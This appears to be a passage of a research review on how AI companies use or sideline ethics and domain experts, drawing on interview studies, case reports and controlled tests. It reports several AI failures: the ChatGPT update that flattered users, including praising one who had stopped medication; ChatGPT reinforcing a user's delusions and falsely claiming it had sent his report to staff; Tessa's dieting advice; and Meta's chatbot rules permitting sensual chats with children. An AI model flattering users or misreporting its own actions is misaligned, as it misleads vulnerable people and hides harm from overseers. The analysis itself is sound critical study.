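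They interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. Almost everything he oversaw required automation. When the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team, he bristled. He said he had never needed to, because each product team had its own standards and a small team could not audit every product. He added that the company was well managed and that "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva was right that a small team could not check everything, but he had little basis for his confidence that there were no problems, because he had never asked the team what it might find.

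Most product staff were friendlier than Siva, and ethics workers generally found them agreeable, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former employee of a large technology company recalled that nobody was hostile, but teams would say they had no time and had to launch. Others described teams that sought an ethics review only after training the model, when reviewers could suggest few practical changes.

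The ethics workers also had to justify their proposals with numbers. A doctoral student called James interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team was supposed to prove that leaving a harmful part of the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Meanwhile, the company kept developing features that increased engagement without demanding such proof for them. It also reorganised its teams so often that he had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to find out what his predecessors had tried.

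Some ethics workers got results by changing how they presented the problem. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. The offices therefore had some real effect, but what they achieved depended heavily on who worked in them and whom those people knew.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The 80% would include an auditor who had seen forty-nine of fifty recommendations adopted, so the figure doesn't measure how often recommendations go unadopted.

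### Minimum viable ethics

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly whether this work changes products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company thinks it can usefully release.

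One interviewee was an applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist had joined the preparations for a major launch to help fix its problems, and was told that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

At other companies, the procedures had more effect. Some ethics teams had started with voluntary reviews and had to plead with product teams to attend. Later, with senior managers' support, the reviews became compulsory, like the existing privacy and security checks. A compulsory review can work as a launch gate, which stops a product from proceeding until a named condition is met. Ethics staff could insist on essential changes before the release and schedule slower ones for later versions. Senior managers appeared to read the documents closely, and sometimes asked whether a team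 had picked only its flattering results. This is the best evidence in either set of interviews that changing a company's procedures can give such advice more weight, although the companies that made reviews compulsory may have been the ones whose managers already cared.

The interviews also suggest that a lack of measurement is not the only reason product teams ignore social harms. One ethics team got a fairness measure built into its company's A/B testing system, so that engineers would see it next to the commercial results. An interviewee said that including it was one thing and "having people take action on it is another". A measure probably has to affect somebody's targets before it changes many decisions.

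Ethics workers made more progress when they could point to a law, a crisis or a defect in the product. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies rarely gave priority to other problems. The economic explanation predicts this, since legal violations, crises and defects can all cost the company money. The psychologist's worry about the companion app would not get priority, at least until a regulator or a newspaper took an interest, because a lonely user who comes back every night does not look like a defect.

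Several interviewees did not want more power. They thought their job was to supply good information and that product managers should make the decision. The applied scientist who had been told that the findings did not matter was frustrated when product teams cut corners to move faster, but still thought product managers should decide, because somebody also had to consider the model's cost and its benefits to users. Abbott's theory of professional rivalry would predict more conflict. People who work for years as advisers may come to see advising as their proper role, or these interviewees may be right about who should decide.

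### Specialists as suppliers of data

Many specialists have no part in these arguments because developers use them only to produce data. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers depended on farmers, radiologists and other experts in the field, but gave them repetitive, standardised tasks and thought of them as data collectors. When the data were poor, developers called the experts lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to improve the data by disciplining them. The developers had little reason to make their own attitudes look worse than they were, but their accounts cannot show whether the data were poor for the reasons they gave.

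In an earlier study, Sambasivan and several co-authors interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States about what happens when developers neglect data quality. The damage tended to build up unnoticed and appear late in a project, and 92% of the practitioners had experienced it. So using experts badly can harm the product even by an engineer's standards.

*Who and What Drives Algorithm Development*, an account by insiders at a start-up that built software to read medical scans, describes how the company decided to use radiologists. An employee asked a radiologist how he recognised a particular feature at the edge of a lung nodule, and the radiologist replied that he compared it with others he had seen over years of experience. The employee told his colleagues that they could probably get the same diagnostic ability from the images, and they agreed to pay radiologists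 to label scans. When somebody asked whether these should be permanent jobs, the employee doubted that the company could keep a radiologist busy and suggested consultants. The company urgently needed people who understood how doctors classify disease and how hospitals work, but it kept hiring data scientists.

The employee may have been right about the images, since a model can learn to recognise a pattern that a radiologist cannot describe. If the insiders' account is fair, the mistake was to assume that radiologists knew nothing useful beyond how to recognise nodules. At a company retreat, a colleague complained that the discussion had included perhaps half the staff because the engineers had done most of the talking. The chief executive replied that nobody had been excluded and that everyone was responsible for speaking up.

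Outsiders have published little fieldwork from inside the companies that build the most capable models. There is more evidence about the market for the specialist labour these companies use. The companies need people with advanced knowledge to write example answers and grade a model's attempts, and much of this work goes through contractors. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that one contractor, Mindrift, advertised more than 5,770 jobs in four months. Mindrift called them "gigs", and the advertisements did not guarantee work. According to the investigation, such contractors build up pools of qualified people largely to win contracts from big technology firms. The number of advertisements is therefore a poor measure of how much expertise goes into a model.

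CWA, an American trade union, wants companies to treat data workers as skilled workers whose knowledge could improve AI systems, and objects to non-disclosure agreements that stop them from speaking out. The union has an interest in better terms for these workers, but the problem it describes also affects employees, not just contractors. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli followed an in-house data team at an Indian AI start-up. As the company reduced the work to fixed rules, it came to value the team less, and the team's young workers had less chance to develop skills.

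Specialists who write or grade a model's answers still influence the product. A psychiatrist who writes good replies to suicidal users may affect millions of conversations, far more than in a clinic. Some companies also give specialists a larger role, as OpenAI did with physicians when it built ChatGPT Health. But a specialist hired only to grade replies has no say in whether the app stores a diagnosis or when the app launches. A company can therefore spend heavily on domain expertise and still give it too little weight in the decisions where it matters most.

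### A team that wanted its experts

Developers can push aside experts they respect. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report on twelve weeks a researcher spent in 2025 with a team building a chatbot to advise university lecturers on teaching. The three developers worked at a private university and collaborated with its teaching centre, whose consultants already gave this kind of advice in person.

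The team wanted to train the chatbot on real consultations, but recording them might have discouraged lecturers from speaking freely. It staged some conversations instead, but the transcripts were too few and too messy. It then built a simulated lecturer that asked questions in writing, and paid 18 experts to answer. This produced more than 130 conversations, still too few to train the model, so the team used them as a pattern for 1,000 artificial ones. It did not have time to check these directly.

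The experts' role in testing shrank too. The developers drafted criteria for a good answer, found them too generic, and held three workshops in which experts improved them. They then asked the experts to score the chatbot's conversations. The scoring was so tedious that the developers took over, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of how an expert would judge. A second language model scored the rest. Its scores sometimes changed when the developers reworded its instructions, and they adjusted the instructions until its scores came closer to the human scores.

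Each of these steps was reasonable, and together they moved the experts from writing the answers to influencing the criteria a machine used to judge those answers. The team was short of time, and its experts found the simulated conversations repetitive and tiring. One could get through only two or three in a sitting. The team had no investors to please and did not think poorly of teaching experts. Companies have more money to pay experts but may find it harder to recruit them. Several of these experts took part because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial product. Even so, one was uneasy about giving the "tips and tricks" of the job to a system that might replace it.

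The study covers only one small team, but it weakens the case for academic practice as a remedy. The team was based at a university, answered to a research ethics committee and worked alongside the experts it needed, yet it still replaced much of the experts' work with cheaper substitutes.

### The same developers, two results

The most informative comparison comes from Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran's *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, which draws on four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company they call Weave. One of the researchers attended the AI developers' meetings, read their internal messages and went with them on visits. The developers had no authority over the staff whose knowledge they needed, so they had to persuade those staff to help.

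In their first project, the developers set out to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products among some 180 stores. The head of supply chain told them that ten employees, called allocators, made these decisions. The allocators all reported to one manager, who emailed them and told them to make time for interviews. Allocation was the core of their job, and they wanted any new tool to be a good one. They explained when they followed the company's sales forecasts and when they overrode them, for instance because they knew a particular store would not sell a product quickly. The developers built a tool that the company adopted widely.

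The second project concerned how many staff each store should have on duty. The same developers used the same methods, but it was much harder to find out who knew the answer. Finance managers watched the figures and suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to plan shifts. About 180 store managers worked under 36 district managers, with further layers of management above them. The developers chose nine store managers to interview but reached only five. At a Los Angeles store, they waited nearly half an hour and then saw an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with the window display. Planning shifts was a small part of a store manager's job, and different people gave conflicting accounts of how they did it. After long experiments, Weave's senior management told the developers to stop.

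The developers had the same education and employer in both projects, and by the second they had more experience with experts. A belief that other people's knowledge is worthless cannot explain why they failed in only one. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the company had arranged the experts' work. But they chose the two projects for the contrast, so the study cannot show how often this happens. Planning shifts may also be the harder problem.

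Weave failed to find and collect expertise, and a company could easily mistake that failure for a lack of any expertise worth having. The same might happen with the companion app. Knowledge of its effect on isolated users may be scattered among customer-support staff, moderators and outside therapists, none of whom focus mainly on the subject. If the company employed one clinician with clear responsibility for it, the developers would at least know whom to ask.

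### Who agrees to talk

Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four who accepted refused to be recorded. Ahlawat and colleagues found people through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and several had been laid off. People who left unhappily may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But employees who know about the most serious cases probably also have the most to lose by describing them, which would make companies look better than they are.

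A larger problem is that both studies relied mainly on interviews with people who worked on ethics. Only four of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, and Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people who worked on ethics. A product manager might remember a meeting differently from the ethics team, as the one where the team asked for a six-week delay and could not say what it was for. At Weave and in the teaching project, a researcher was present during the work and could hear from both sides, so their accounts of what happened deserve more trust, even though neither study took place in an engineering-led firm.

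Many ethics workers work in or close to engineering. Ahlawat and colleagues' 26 interviewees included nine engineers and ten product or project managers, yet they lacked authority over products and struggled to get changes made. If companies discounted this advice mainly because it came from another discipline, ethics workers with a technical background should have had an easier time. Neither study compared those with and without such a background, but the interviews fit an explanation based on launch dates, targets and control of the product better than one based on what engineers learn at university. The radiology start-up is the clearest exception, because its staff seem to have believed that machine learning was the knowledge that mattered and that medicine could be added as needed.

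The interviews are fairly strong evidence that the ethics workers' advice often had little influence, but they don't show that companies underweighted it, because they cannot establish whether the advice was good. Neither study checked past warnings against what later happened, and some interviewees admitted that even when a product did change, they found it hard to say what harm they had prevented.

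## Case reports of harm and what they show about missing or overruled expertise

Case reports start with a product that went wrong and work back to what people knew beforehand. The danger was real in each case, so the remaining questions are whether a specialist would probably have foreseen it, whether the company would have acted on a warning, and what else could explain the decision. In the cases below, DoNotPay and Uber lacked some of the expertise they needed, a vendor removed expertise from a finished product, OpenAI gave more weight to its test results than to expertise, and Meta's own reviewers signed off.

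### A robot lawyer that no lawyer tested

DoNotPay sold a subscription, for a time at $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The company promised that customers could describe a problem to a chatbot and get demand letters, court papers, prenuptial agreements and much else. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, alleged in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025) that employees had never tested the quality of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and that the company had not employed or retained lawyers to do so.

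According to the complaint, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase. The chatbot then invited questions or concerns, but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about saved personal details. The customer received a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer who tried the chatbot once would have noticed that it never asked for the date of the assault, which can determine whether it is too late to sue.

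A specialist would have foreseen the problem, but DoNotPay is much less likely to have listened, judging by its response when lawyers did warn it about its claims. The State Bar of California opened an investigation in November 2021, and two months later the chief executive promised to stop calling the service a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company kept using the phrase even after the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023. A lawyer on the staff would have had to tell the company that this phrase, one of the product's main attractions, was untrue.

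DoNotPay promised to comply and then didn't. The company might have seen the Bar as a profession guarding its territory, as Abbott's theory would predict, but that doesn't explain the broken promise. The FTC doesn't act for lawyers, and its commissioners approved the final order by five votes to none.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 subscribers at $36 every two months would pay in a year. Under the FTC's order, it can claim that its service performs like a professional only if it has evidence "based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area". The order requires this evidence only for advertising claims, so DoNotPay could still sell a legal document that no lawyer has checked, as long as it doesn't make claims about the document that it can't support.

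### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Fortune (2019) quoted investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's engineers seem to have forgotten that people cross roads where they shouldn't, which anyone who studies traffic could have told them.

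The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a more complicated account in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", then predicted the object's path from its probable goal and its earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions.

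| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
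| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a full second before braking in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. By the time it ended, even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between Volvo's radar and its own. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

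The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and the behaviour of Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

People at Uber knew about jaywalkers but did not build that knowledge into the software. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The loss of Herzberg's earlier positions was an ordinary engineering fault, which another engineer would have been more likely to find than a psychologist.

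Uber seems to have lacked expertise in how people supervise machines. Psychologists have studied this for decades in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and have found that people are poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. In the autumn of 2017 Uber made the problem worse by removing the second person from each test car. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings from the operator-facing cameras, though between April 2017 and February 2018 the recordings had revealed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

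A specialist in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would very probably have predicted an inattentive operator. It is harder to say whether Uber would have acted on that prediction. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group, had emailed seven executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the cars were often in accidents and the operators were badly trained. Fortune (2018) quoted his advice to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety". He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

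Five days is too short to tell whether the executives would have ignored him. Uber's reasons for switching from two operators to one are more informative. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the second person's task simple enough for one operator to do both jobs, and that using one operator let it run more test cars. A psychologist who objected to the switch would have had to persuade Uber despite both reasons.

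After the crash, Uber put the second person back in its test cars, installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away, and hired experienced safety managers. Its engineers also found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on by changing the frequency of their own radars. None of this required new science. Missing expertise probably played a larger part here than at DoNotPay, because nobody in charge of testing was responsible for considering what a bored operator would do. But Uber already knew, without a psychologist's help, that operators used their phones, because it had dismissed nine of them for it.

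### A chatbot that psychologists wrote and a vendor changed

Expertise can also disappear from a product after its release. A team that included the clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built Tessa, a chatbot to help prevent eating disorders, with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as a rule-based program for adult women at risk. It could only choose among replies its designers had written, because they thought AI was not ready for these users. According to Futurism, Tessa went through a six-month clinical trial before NEDA put it on the charity's website in February 2022.

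Later that year Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot in May 2023. Tessa told her that she could lose one or two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Many doctors would give an overweight patient similar advice, but focusing on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

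The parties disagree about how this happened. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. They also disagree about an earlier complaint from the head of another eating-disorder charity, who reported in October 2022 that Tessa was telling users to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said those words came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written them.

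Tessa's original design may have been less safe than its makers believed. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (2023) disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, since it included a proprietary algorithm for varying its responses. When one user wrote of hating their own appearance and having no friends or achievements, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their "great qualities". Although psychologists had taken great care over the program, it failed to detect distress that a human volunteer would have noticed.

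Even so, the specialists had foreseen the danger in Maxwell's case, which was why they wrote every reply in advance. Somebody would probably have acted on a warning, since NEDA acted within a day of getting the screenshots, and Cass says it corrected earlier messages when NEDA reported them. Of the cases here, Tessa most strongly supports the claim that leaving specialists out of a decision causes trouble. The missing safeguard was a simple rule that nobody could change how Tessa produced its answers without a clinician's approval. The clinical trial could not help, because it had tested a different program from the one Maxwell used.

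Money may have contributed, because Cass ran Tessa for free and, by NEDA's account, upgraded all its products together, so making an exception for a client that paid nothing would have been an extra expense. How much harm the advice did is also uncertain. Maxwell and the head of the other charity both worked in the field, and neither NEDA nor Cass has identified a patient whom the advice made worse.

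### Good test results and a bad feeling

The most widely discussed failure is the version of ChatGPT that flattered users, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about its decision to release that version, though this is still the company's own account.

In training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

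A relatively small weight on user ratings can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply totals 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds about 0.29, when the main signal still counts for more than twice as much as the ratings.

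The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some employees who tested it by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but had not yet included their work in that process.

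Some testers had a bad feeling about the model, but its scores were good, and the company chose to release it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists of US government agencies, collects examples that users reported. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI estimated at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even if such replies were rare, they could reach many unwell people.

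OpenAI describes the uneasy testers as "experienced model designers" who knew the company's rules for model behaviour thoroughly. They weren't psychologists, although critics often cite this episode as a case of engineers ignoring psychologists. The disagreement was within one profession, and the testers had the right background and presumably their colleagues' respect, but the company still put an A/B test ahead of their doubts. The case therefore supports the explanation based on measurement.

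People could also foresee flattery without a clinician. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic found that models trained to predict human preferences often rated a convincing, flattering answer above an accurate one. OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy in its models. A psychiatrist could have explained which users would suffer most, and might have tested the model early on with a message from a patient who had just stopped taking medication. The reply would have given the company a transcript to debate, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling.

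OpenAI has called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even when the test results look good. The decision is harder to judge given what the company knew at the time. The warning was vague, and some testers worried more about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If testers had doubts about every update, the company had little reason to stop for this one. But waiting would have done little harm, because users already had a working model. Even a small chance of serious harm would have justified another week of testing, which the company could have used to find out what the testers had noticed.

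In its brief, Georgetown Law suggests that the background to the update was less innocent. OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and two weeks before the update the *Financial Times* had reported that the company had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. Georgetown Law also asks who authorised the release, which OpenAI doesn't disclose in its account.

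### Complaints and lawsuits

Restoring the old model did not end the problem. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained his permission to analyse more than a million words of the conversation. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when he applied them to the transcript. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him it had sent the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review, which it had no way of doing.

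Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he wrote back that this was a serious report of psychological harm, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler sympathises with the support staff, who receive an enormous number of messages and often lack the training to help users in crisis. Most people would have recognised an emergency in Brooks's first email without clinical training, so OpenAI needed a way to get such emails to someone who could act on them at least as much as it needed clinical knowledge. The company has since appointed a council of outside experts on well-being.

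Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

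The states could win without showing that OpenAI ignored a specialist, because a claim that a company misled the public about safety depends mainly on what it told people and whether that was true, as in the DoNotPay case. Internal documents may therefore be better evidence than the verdicts of whether OpenAI underweighted outside expertise. American courts can require a company to hand over emails and memos, which could show whether and when clinicians warned OpenAI, and who replied. Even that record would be one-sided, because lawyers for the injured will look for the warnings that came true.

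### Reviewers who approved

Meta staff who might have objected appear to have approved rules that let the company's chatbots engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the rules in August 2025 in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, offer false medical info*, based on an internal document of more than 200 pages. The document set out which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. It did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

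Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualises children.

A child psychologist would certainly have objected to the examples, but so would nearly any parent. Although none of the jobs that Reuters listed requires training in child development, it is therefore hard to blame a lack of specialised knowledge. Perhaps few of the reviewers read all 200 pages. Lawyers may have asked only whether the examples were legal, and each department may have assumed that another was responsible for children. Reviewers may also have noticed the examples and accepted them because stricter rules would have made the chatbots less engaging. Reuters' account and Meta's reply are consistent with any of these explanations.

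If the first explanation is right, this is the second form of decoupling that Ali and colleagues describe, in which staff follow a procedure that has little effect. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews suggested that compulsory reviews give ethics staff more influence. But at Meta, several departments and an ethicist reviewed and approved rules that the company disowned as soon as a journalist asked about them. Approval by reviewers from several disciplines means little unless a specific person is accountable for each part of what they approve.

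### Harms that specialists prevented

For most of 2022, Tessa's prewritten replies may have kept many people from getting diet tips, but journalists reported on the designers' caution only after Cass had undone it. When a specialist persuades a company to drop a dangerous feature, there is usually no victim, investigation or case report.

The invented example of the thousand features shows how much this can hide. A company that ignored all 125 of the specialist's warnings would release 30 harmful features against advice. A company that followed four in five warnings, chosen without regard to which were correct, would delay 100 flagged features and prevent 24 harms. It would still release 26 harmful features, 6 of them against advice. A reporter who investigated one of those six would find a correct warning that a manager had overruled, just as they would at the company that ignored every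 warning.

Published cases can make specialists look better than they are, but a manager's own experience can make them look worse. If delays give the careful company time to fix any faults, its managers see 100 delays and no disasters. They cannot tell which 24 delays prevented serious harm and which 76 were unnecessary, so they may conclude that the specialist's warnings are always false alarms.

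Cases also come to light mainly when someone has the power to demand records or a reason to leak them. The NTSB could reconstruct the six seconds before the car hit Herzberg because the car had logged them and federal law directs the agency to investigate such crashes. No agency routinely investigates chatbot conversations that end in harm. Brooks's case is known in detail only because he kept his transcripts and gave them to a journalist and then to Adler. The careful company in the example could assess its specialist by testing the versions it held back, using simulated users or volunteers with a clinician present, and counting how many would have done harm.

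## Controlled tests of AI products by outside specialists

Outside specialists can avoid much of the trouble with hindsight by testing a product on cases they choose in advance. They can decide on the right answers before they see the product's answers, and report every result, successes as well as failures. But such a test cannot show whom a company consulted or ignored.

### A health algorithm that predicted spending

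Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments with a family doctor. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers worked in public health, medicine and business, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

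The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was meant to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy label, a measurable quantity that a model learns to predict in place of what matters. It was convenient because insurance claims record each patient's costs, whereas no record contains a single measure of health. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

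To check for bias, the researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score *R* had the same average outcome *Y*:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

The algorithm roughly met this condition when *Y* was cost. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the algorithm failed when *Y* was illness, because Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

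Both results can hold because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely obstacles to care, such as transport, time off work and distrust between patients and doctors. Even an algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would have ranked a Black patient below an equally ill White one.

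The researchers then trained three new versions that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each version ranked highest.

| The version predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
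| active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining the algorithm to predict illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients above the cut-off. The paper's best-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. None of the retrained versions came close to 46.5%.

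When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

People who knew health care well had also accepted cost as the label, so a failure to consult doctors doesn't seem to explain the choice. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar ones. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients with the same need, but nobody seems to have connected that knowledge with the choice of label.

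Doctors who later saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the sickest patients at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Clinical expertise applied after scoring therefore corrected much less of the bias than a better initial choice of label would have.

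### People who leave things out

A chatbot can identify the right answer but still fail to convey it to the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK were asked to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

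When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at deciding what to do than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

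The conversations failed at two points. First, people often left out important information, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Second, many people who received a correct suggestion failed to pick it out. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate.

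The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

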